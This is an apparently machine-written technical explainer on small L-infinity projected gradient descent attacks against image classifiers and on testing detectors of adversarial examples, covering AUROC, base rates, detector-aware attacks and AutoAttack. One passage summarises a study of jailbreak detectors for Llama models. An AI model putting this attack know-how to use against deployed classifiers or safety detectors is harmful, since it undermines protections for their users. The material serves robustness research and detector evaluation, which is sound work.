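# Small L-infinity PGD attacks and their use in testing adversarial example detectors

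## What adversarial examples are and how a detector is tested on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, is a photograph of a panda. A neural network labels the photograph correctly but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a widely used method for making such copies. It changes an image in many small steps and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its starting value.

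Much of the research on PGD concerns classifiers that can withstand it, but researchers also use it to test detectors, which are programs that inspect an input and flag it if it looks like an attack. Testing a detector requires inputs already known to be attacked or clean. PGD makes these easy to produce, because the experimenter knows which images the attack changed.

### The classifier and its gradient

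An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a label. Research in this field often uses two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier receives an MNIST image as 784 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image, which has three colour channels, as 3,072. These numbers are usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

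The last layer of the network produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest probability. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the correct label. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In this example, it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

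During training, an algorithm computes how the loss depends on the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image's pixels to increase the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which contains one number per pixel. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker brightens pixels with positive numbers and darkens pixels with negative ones. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient efficiently.

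### Why small changes are enough

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported adversarial examples in deep networks. They searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error and found that a barely perceptible change could alter the predicted label. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early instances of such attacks to 1988 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It says researchers showed in 2004 that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers in spam filters, and it credits a second group with independently finding a gradient-based method in 2013.

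*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples mainly because they behave linearly. The cause had been unclear, and some researchers had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In the linear case, a single unit multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker moves every input by a small amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the sum rises by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights.

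Suppose there are 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 picture, all the weights have size 0.1, and ε is 0.01. The sum rises by about 3.1, although no input moves by more than a hundredth of its range. Adding that much to the smallest of the three logits above would change the label. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because the changes mostly cancel. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the sum typically shifts by about 0.06. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. The one-step attack they based on this reasoning fooled a wide variety of models.

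### Norms and the budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Given a distance measure and a small number ε, a changed input x′ is an adversarial example of the natural input x if the distance between them is at most ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. Many papers also require that the classifier gets x right. A detector test needs this extra condition, since otherwise an image that the classifier would have gotten wrong without any change would count as a successful attack.

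The distance is usually a norm of the difference between the two images. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root. Imagine an image of four pixels and the change

(0.03, −0.04, 0, 0).

Its L-infinity norm is 0.04. Its L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. Now let the attacker move the other two pixels by 0.04 as well. The L-infinity norm is still 0.04, while the L2 norm has grown to about 0.075. An L-infinity limit therefore puts no price on touching more pixels, and an attack under such a limit tends to spread a faint change over the whole image. An L2 limit allows a large change in a few places if the rest stays nearly still. (There is also L0, which simply counts the pixels that changed.)

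The budget, written ε, is the largest L-infinity change an attack may make. With a budget of 0.04, a pixel at 0.50 may end anywhere from 0.46 to 0.54. The size of the budget greatly affects detection.

A small L-infinity attack is better thought of as a measurement tool than as a model of real attackers, because everyone can reproduce it and its size is known exactly. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting highly limited, but defend it because it is well defined and because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. NIST describes one study of real attacks, in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation.

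### The detector test

To test a detector, the experimenter takes a trained classifier and a set of test images that it classifies correctly, and runs an attack such as PGD to make a changed copy of each image. The attacked copies are the positives, which the detector should flag, and the originals are the negatives. Without information about which images were attacked, the detector gives each one a score, where a higher score means the image is more suspicious. The experimenter then compares the scores with the correct labels.

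Every such test should check whether the attacks fool the classifier, since an attack that fails to change the label only adds faint noise to the image. *GraphRectify* (2026), a study that moves detectors from one network to another, therefore reports the classifier's accuracy on clean and attacked images alongside the detection scores, to show that the attacks worked. If many attacks fail, the experimenter has to decide whether to keep them, because a test that includes them measures detection of the perturbation rather than detection of successful attacks.

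A detector flags every input whose score is above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold usually raises both rates and never reduces either. A detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%, but it is useless because its false positive rate is also 100%.

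### AUROC by hand

Because both rates depend on the threshold, papers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a single number that does not. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), which concerns tampering with a surgical robot, interprets the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen attacked item has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

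Suppose a detector gives three attacked images the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean images the scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each attacked image with each clean one gives nine pairs. The attacked image at 0.9 outscores all three clean images, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 each outscore two. That makes seven wins in nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half a win.

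The longer name comes from a graph. Lower the threshold step by step and record the two rates:

| Threshold | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.75 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.25 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.10 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives a staircase with height 1/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest. The area under it is 1/9 + 6/9 = 7/9, the same as before.

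AUROC is useful for research because researchers can use it to compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, and because it does not depend on the ratio of attacked to clean images in the test set. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, does depend on that ratio, and so does the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

In the table, one clean image has a high score, so avoiding all false alarms requires a threshold above 0.8. At that threshold, the detector catches only one attack in three.

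Real detectors can fail this way on a much larger scale. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety training. The inputs are text rather than images, but the same statistics apply. On one family of jailbreaks aimed at Llama-3, a detector had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the jailbreaks when its threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate.

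A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks at a low false positive rate. Suppose every attacked input gets the same score, and that score is higher than those of 92% of clean inputs. The AUROC is then 0.92. But the other 8% of clean inputs score higher than every attack, so a threshold that only 5% of clean inputs exceed is too high to catch any attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found a case close to this on another model, Llama-2, where detection of the same family of attacks rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a stated low false positive rate, with AUROC as a supplement. *RTD-Guard* (2026), on attacks that swap words in a text, reports both figures, though it uses a lenient false positive rate of 10%.

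Even a good pair of rates can describe a bad alarm. Take a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. The other 99,900 are clean, and it flags 4,995 of those. It has raised 5,090 alarms, of which 95 are correct, or about 1.9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

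P(attack | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019.

The same detector would look excellent in a laboratory test. These tests usually have equal numbers of attacked and clean images, so 95% of its alarms would be correct. The results differ between the two settings only because the proportion of attacks among the inputs differs.

Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer installation that logs a million events a day, about twenty of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Cutting its true positive rate from 100% to 70% would lower that share only to about 58%. When attacks are rare, the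 share of genuine alarms depends mostly on the false positive rate. Researchers still often overlook this. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), which reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences, found that more than half used performance measures at least partly unsuited to the application.

For half the alarms in the example above to be correct, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.1%. An experiment with 200 clean images cannot measure a rate that low, because a single false alarm is already 0.5%. The false positive rate also depends on the kind of clean inputs used. When Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate on tidy, curated prompts and then applied it to prompts from real users, their main detector's rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. A test that takes all its clean images from one dataset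 cannot reveal such a shift.

### Two kinds of detector

Some detectors learn from attacked examples. The experimenter attacks a set of training images and trains a second classifier to tell the attacked images from the clean ones. Other detectors learn only from clean data. They learn, for instance, the typical pattern of activity inside the network and flag inputs that depart from it. Axelsson made a similar distinction in intrusion detection, between systems that look for behaviour defined in advance as forbidden and systems that flag anything unusual.

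A detector trained and tested on PGD examples may have learned to recognise only that attack. In one of the two test settings in *NCCR* (2025), a detector trained on PGD examples scored an AUROC of 0.997 on PGD. The same kind of detector scored 0.913 on PGD when trained on JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels heavily. Carlini and colleagues warn against using one attack for both training and testing, because the result is likely to overstate how robust a defence is.

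A detector fitted only to clean data avoids this objection, though not always completely, because its designer still has to choose settings, such as which layer of the network to watch or where to put the threshold. If the designer tries several settings and keeps whichever best separates PGD images from clean ones, the detector has been tuned using knowledge of the attack. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* treats tuning on the test data as a pitfall in its own right. Designers can avoid it by making these choices on separate data before looking at the test set.

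### Fixed and detector-aware attacks

Everything so far assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attack of this kind, called a fixed attack, targets only the classifier, and the detector is then tested on the results. A detector-aware attacker knows about the detector and tries to fool both it and the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner distinguished three levels of knowledge. The attacker may know nothing about the detector, may know its design and how it was trained but not the trained detector itself, or may know everything about it, including its parameters.

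Security researchers see little value in tests that use only fixed attacks. Carlini and colleagues write that such an evaluation is "of very limited utility". They also report that Carlini and Wagner regret not explaining why they included an attacker with no knowledge of the defence, and do not want later papers to cite theirs to justify that setting. The reasoning follows an old principle of cryptography, that a defender should not rely on keeping the method secret. NIST also wants defences tested against strong attacks designed with the defence in mind, and notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that looked sound against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

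This argument is persuasive for security claims. Carlini and colleagues extend it to research with other motives, arguing that such work also needs to know a defence's worst case, but this may ask too much. An experimenter who wants to know whether a detector responds to unusual activity in a network can learn something from a fixed attack, as long as nobody takes the score as a guarantee against real attackers. Failure is more informative than success, which shows only that the detector passed the easiest test. A detector that misses an attack designed without knowledge of it has no chance against one designed to evade it. Tehabsim and colleagues used only published jailbreaks for this reason, to find out whether their detectors had gaps before any attacker had adapted to them.

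## How projected gradient descent builds an attack inside a fixed bound

A detector test needs images that fool the classifier while staying within a known distance of the originals. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the making of such an image as an optimisation problem and used PGD to solve it. Let x be an image with correct label y, and let δ be the change that the attacker adds. The attacker wants to

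maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

where L is the classifier's loss. Mądry and colleagues call this the inner maximisation problem, because it forms one half of a larger problem about training robust classifiers.

PGD tries to raise the loss, which does not always make the predicted label wrong. If the correct class has a probability above 0.5 (a cross-entropy loss below 0.69), the label must be right. With ten classes, if that probability is below 0.1 (a loss above 2.30), the label must be wrong. Between those values the label can be either, so an attack can raise the loss substantially and still fail.

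Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, which describes a public ranking of robust classifiers, note that computing exactly how often a classifier withstands every allowed change is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. No known algorithm does this quickly as networks grow, so exact answers are out of reach for large ones. PGD gives an approximate answer.

### The sign step

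Close to x, the loss is roughly a linear function of the pixels:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i. The L-infinity bound limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. The best change is therefore

δ = ε × sign(g),

and it raises the approximate loss by ε × (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

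Suppose the gradient for three pixels is (5, −0.01, 2) and ε is 0.04. The best change is (0.04, −0.04, 0.04), which raises the approximate loss by 0.04 × 7.01, or about 0.28. The middle pixel moves the full distance although it contributes almost nothing to that rise. Under an L2 limit, the best change would be proportional to the gradient, and the middle pixel would hardly move.

Goodfellow and colleagues took this step once, at full size, and named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one run of backpropagation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images. A stronger network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, no other change within the bound increases the loss more than FGSM does. A logistic model that separated threes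 from sevens with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate on FGSM images at the same ε.

### Projection as a clip

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway through a full-size step. PGD takes smaller steps, of size α, and recomputes the gradient after each one. Several steps can move a pixel more than ε from its original value. If that happens, the algorithm replaces the image with the nearest one that the bound allows, which is the projection in the method's name.

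Write u for the image after a step and z for the allowed image nearest to it. The squared distance between them is (u₁ − z₁)² + … + (uₙ − zₙ)². Each pixel has its own term and its own limits, so each term can be minimised alone. If uᵢ lies within the limits, the best zᵢ is uᵢ itself. If not, it is the nearer limit:

zᵢ = min(xᵢ + ε, max(xᵢ − ε, uᵢ)).

Projection clips every pixel to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. A second clip keeps the pixel between 0 and 1 so that the image stays valid. The original value xᵢ always satisfies both limits, so the two clips together give the nearest image that satisfies both. With ε = 0.04, a pixel at 0.98 may end anywhere from 0.94 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues describe MNIST images as essentially binary, so for most pixels the second clip removes about half of the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε.

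### The algorithm

The experimenter chooses the budget ε, the step size α, the number of steps and the number of restarts. PGD then runs as follows.

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel of the original image, and clip to the valid range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, using the correct label.
3. Add α to each pixel whose gradient is positive and subtract α from each pixel whose gradient is negative.
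4. Clip each pixel to within ε of its original value, then to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Go back to the gradient computation until the chosen number of steps is complete.
6. Repeat everything from a new random start for each restart, and keep a result that fools the classifier if any run has produced one.

PGD always clips the perturbed image relative to the original image. If it clipped relative to the image from the previous step, the changes could add up to more than ε. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because Mądry and colleagues describe it as gradient descent on the negative of the loss.

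The loop predates the paper by Mądry and colleagues. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) as the basic iterative method, which starts at the original image. They measured pixels in grey levels from 0 to 255, moved each pixel by one level per step, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. A budget of 8 levels therefore gets ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of its allowed range. On the 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet, this method produced better adversarial images than FGSM at budgets below 48 levels. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point instead and use restarts.

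PGD implementations differ in whether they stop once the label changes. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) always runs every step without checking for success. After the label has changed, the remaining steps keep raising the loss and usually make the classifier more confident in its mistake. Detector tests with the same ε can therefore use rather different adversarial examples, depending on whether the attack stops early.

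### Three pixels by hand

A logistic model with weights (2, −3, 1) and no bias computes one logit, the weighted sum of three pixels. It predicts class A if the logit is positive and class B if it is negative, and the probability of class A is 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). For the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), the logit is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, so the model predicts A, the correct class in this example, with probability 0.60.

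The loss rises as the logit falls. Its gradient is −(1 − 0.60) × (2, −3, 1), or about (−0.8, 1.2, −0.4), and the signs are (−, +, −). The attacker darkens the outer pixels and brightens the middle one. With a step size of 0.04, a budget of 0.1 and no random start, the attack goes like this:

| Step | Pixels | Logit | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.46, 0.44, 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
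| 2 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.52 | −0.08 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.45 |

The label changes at step 2. Step 3 would move each pixel 0.12 from its original value, but clipping limits the change to 0.10. Further steps change nothing because every pixel is at its limit and the gradient still points outward. An implementation that stops at the first success returns an image with a maximum pixel change of 0.08, while one that runs every step reaches 0.10 and a lower logit.

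With a budget of 0.05, the first step is the same, but the clip cuts the second one short at (0.45, 0.45, 0.55), where the logit is 0.1. The attack fails, and more steps or restarts would not help, because a change of size ε lowers the logit by at most ε × (2 + 3 + 1) = 6ε. The logit starts at 0.4, so the attack can succeed only if ε exceeds 0.4/6, or about 0.067.

In this model, a single FGSM step of 0.1 reaches the same final image as PGD because the signs of the gradient never change. PGD's additional steps are worth the extra computation in a deep network, where the signs change between steps.

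### Mądry and colleagues' experiments

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale (about 0.031) and steps of 2, taking 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. Both budgets became reference points for later work.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether PGD gets stuck at poor local maxima. A local maximum is a point where every small change lowers the loss, and a deep network's loss has many of them. For a few images from each dataset, the paper reports the final losses of PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended far apart, at distances close to those between random points in the allowed box, and the directions to the end points were nearly at right angles to each other. Yet the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The paper concludes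 that the starting point matters little, and conjectures that no attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will find much higher maxima than PGD does. Methods that use only gradients are called first-order, so the paper describes PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary.

If PGD comes close to the worst allowed change, it is also useful for training. In adversarial training, each step first attacks the images and then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this with FGSM, weighting clean and attacked images equally, and had cut one network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained with FGSM learned to classify FGSM images correctly but had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD images worked if the network was large enough, but small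 networks ended up predicting the same class for every image.

The table shows the accuracy of their two main robust networks when the attacker had full access to them.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 steps (CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps (MNIST) or 20 steps (CIFAR-10) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps with 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

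For comparison, the same MNIST architecture with ordinary training had an accuracy of 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% on FGSM images. These figures are now dated, and by 2021 the top CIFAR-10 entry in *RobustBench* had an accuracy of 66.56% under attack at the same budget. But as in the table, testing with only FGSM or a short run of PGD still makes a robust network look better than it is.

### Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

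*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD arguably the most widely used and powerful first-order attack. PGD has held up well for the networks on which Mądry and colleagues based their conjecture. Later, stronger tests lowered the accuracy of their released models only to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and 88.50% on MNIST.

The 100,000 restarts are weaker evidence about other networks, because all those runs used the same loss function and the same kind of fixed-size step. If either were badly suited to a network, every run would be affected in the same way, and the final losses could cluster just as tightly far below the true maximum. Restarts protect against little besides an unlucky starting point. This matters because, as Croce and colleagues explain, the accuracy left after an attack is only an upper bound on the classifier's true robustness, and a poor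 step size or too few steps makes that bound loose.

The simplest such mistake is a step that is too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests cybersecurity classifiers, describes earlier experiments in which PGD was weaker than FGSM on both datasets. Reviewers found this odd because PGD is meant to refine FGSM. The step size had been 0.01. With larger steps, PGD grew steadily stronger and overtook FGSM at 0.05 and above. The same problem can occur with any input, although the paper treats it as specific to normalised tabular data. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.1, a third of a budget of 0.3. The paper recommends a step size of ε divided by the number of steps, which allows a total movement of at most ε. From an unperturbed start, a pixel then reaches its limit only if its gradient never changes sign. From a random start, it may have to travel as far as 2ε.

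Large steps cause a different problem. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so the steps do not get shorter near a maximum. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the loss is highest at 0.53, and the step size is 0.04. The pixel moves to 0.54, then back to 0.50, and keeps alternating between the two without reaching 0.53. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) makes the general point that such a step-size rule need not converge even on convex problems, the easiest kind in optimisation.

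Doldo and colleagues used this flaw to save computation. PGD is deterministic after its random start, so if it returns to an image it has already visited, it will repeat the same loop forever. Their version stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stops when one recurs. In the loops they saw, the attack jumped between points on the boundary of the allowed box, on either side of the best one. On twelve robust models, with a limit of 1,000 steps per image, model accuracy was exactly the same under the shortened attack as under the full one. The shortened attack saved more than 95% of the steps on some models, about 42% to 46% on two, and less than 2% on another two.

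No single step size solves either problem, because the best one depends on the network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with 100 steps and five restarts at three step sizes. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε left accuracies of 44.93%, 44.83% and 46.46%, so the choice hardly mattered. On a network with a different defence, the same steps left 17.04%, 13.79% and 4.39%. A step of 2ε can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and Croce and Hein suggest that on such networks PGD works better as an informed random search than as gradient ascent.

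### When the gradient vanishes

Even a well-chosen step size doesn't help if the gradient is zero. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the image is a sum with one term per class. The correct class's term is multiplied by p − 1, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to that class, and every other class's term is multiplied by that class's own probability. If the classifier is almost certain of the right answer, all these factors are close to zero.

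In exact arithmetic this would not stop the attack, because the sign of a tiny number is still +1 or −1, but computers round very small numbers to zero. If logits of 2, 1 and 0 are multiplied by 1,000, the label stays the same, but the second class's probability falls to about e^(−1000), which is too small for the computer to store. The stored gradient is exactly zero, so its sign is also zero and the attack changes no pixels. A network can therefore look robust only because its logits are large.

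Croce and Hein showed that the scale of a model's logits can weaken PGD, using a CIFAR-10 model from another paper. With the original logits, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel and PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't change the model's predicted classes, but it made the same attack much more effective. Researchers call it gradient masking when an attack fails because the gradient is uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

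Where the loss surface is smooth, a small but nonzero gradient also limits how much a single PGD step can raise the loss, whichever direction the step takes. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) proves a bound for a version of PGD whose steps have L2 length α. If K limits how fast the gradient can change from place to place, one step raises the loss by at most α‖g‖ + Kα²/2, where ‖g‖ is the L2 norm of the gradient. For the sign step, the same argument gives a bound of α × (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) + Knα²/2.

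### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein responded with two changes to PGD. The first is Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε, so that the search can range over the whole box, and may halve the step size at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size was not halved at that checkpoint. After each halving, it resumes from the best image found so far. Each update also uses momentum, which keeps part of the previous movement.

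The other change replaces the loss with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The DLR is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, with a minus sign in front. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, it is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5, so scaling up the logits does not shrink the gradient. The DLR is positive only when the classifier gets the image wrong.

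The new loss mattered more than the new step-size rule. Across 43 robust models, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD with cross-entropy left 54.00%. With the DLR loss, fixed-step PGD left 50.47% and APGD left 48.53%. In the most extreme case, APGD with cross-entropy left a CIFAR-10 model with 89.48% accuracy, while APGD with a targeted form of DLR reduced it to zero. Both attacks use only gradients, so the conjecture about first-order attackers, if extended to networks like this one, is false for PGD with its usual cross-entropy loss. It may still be roughly right for PGD with a loss chosen to suit the network.

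AutoAttack combines these tools with two attacks of other kinds. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the same four parts that Croce and Hein chose:

- APGD with cross-entropy loss;
- APGD with targeted DLR loss, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn;
- targeted FAB, a minimum-distance attack that also uses gradients;
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help, and needs no gradients.

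AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein tested it on 49 models whose defences involve no randomness. For all but one, it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower. One attack can succeed where another fails. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was stronger than any of the gradient-based attacks.

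The standard version of AutoAttack runs the four attacks in order, each one only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. On an undefended classifier, APGD with cross-entropy usually breaks nearly every image before the other attacks start. A detector test that uses AutoAttack on such a network therefore mostly uses APGD images, which affects how easily detectors recognise the attacked images.

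Doldo and colleagues report that fixed-step PGD often beats APGD, but their figures are hard to accept. For one widely used CIFAR-10 model, they report that APGD with cross-entropy left an accuracy of 69.35%, while Croce and Hein had reported 61.47% with the same loss and budget. The two papers' results for fixed-step PGD on that model are close, at 62.01% and 61.86%, which suggests a problem in Doldo and colleagues' APGD runs. Their early-stopping result does not depend on this comparison.

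### How many steps an attack needs

Most of these failures involve networks with defences. PGD usually fools a standard classifier almost immediately. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet network with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, and the attack took a median of three steps to produce a wrong label. Successful attacks on robust models were also quick, with a median of two or three steps. Nearly all of the computation went into images on which the attack never succeeded.

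In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) followed PGD step by step on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The study compared a standard network with two networks adversarially trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Each attack took 20 steps, with a step size of a quarter of the budget, on 3,000 images that the network had classified correctly. At an attack budget of 0.1, the standard network's failures were concentrated at the first step. The network trained at 0.1 failed at widely scattered steps, while the one trained at 0.2 still classified many images correctly after all 20 steps.

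Durgule also compared the average loss during the attack at a budget of 0.1 and found similar curves for the two robust networks, with final values of 0.388 and 0.440. This is to be expected, because the networks' accuracies at that budget are also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. Durgule instead takes the similarity as evidence that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, citing accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, but those are for a budget of 0.2. The paper's finding about the direction of the gradient is more persuasive. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 was slightly more robust at a budget of 0.1 despite its less steady gradients, so a steady gradient doesn't indicate a robust network.

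Three steps are not always enough, and very small budgets can need many more. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) attacked 42 image-recognition networks with a budget of 0.375/255, less than half a grey level, using five restarts. Going from 10 steps to 100 lowered one network's accuracy by 27.7 percentage points and another's by only 1.7. A plausible reason is that a tiny budget leaves many images close to the point where an attack just succeeds, so a slightly better search decides the outcome. If the success rate falls when an experimenter shrinks the budget, too few steps may be part of the cause, and running the attack for more steps on the same images will show whether they are.

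## How large the budget should be and why small experiments keep it small

A budget of 0.375/255 is smaller than the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. Most digital images use eight bits for each colour value, which gives 256 levels, so one level is 1/255, or about 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1. Saving such an image after an attack this small rounds every pixel back to its original value, which removes the attack.

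### Grey levels and other units

If an attack changes all *n* pixel values by exactly ε, the L2 norm of the change is √(nε²) = ε√n, the largest the budget allows. An MNIST image has 784 values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so the largest norm is 28ε for MNIST and about 55.4ε for CIFAR-10.

| Budget | Grey levels | Longest L2 change, MNIST | Longest L2 change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
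| 2/255 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 0.88 | 1.74 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 2.80 | 5.54 |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.40 | 16.63 |
| 0.5 | 127.5 | 14.00 | 27.71 |

Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, nearly ten times their CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. This larger budget is workable on MNIST because the images are almost pure black and white. An attack can lower a white stroke from 1 to 0.7 and raise the black background from 0 to 0.3, which still leaves a contrast of 0.4. A photograph depends on much smaller differences between pixels, and a budget of 0.2 can erase any difference of up to 0.4. Carlini and colleagues report that people can often still read MNIST digits at 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable.

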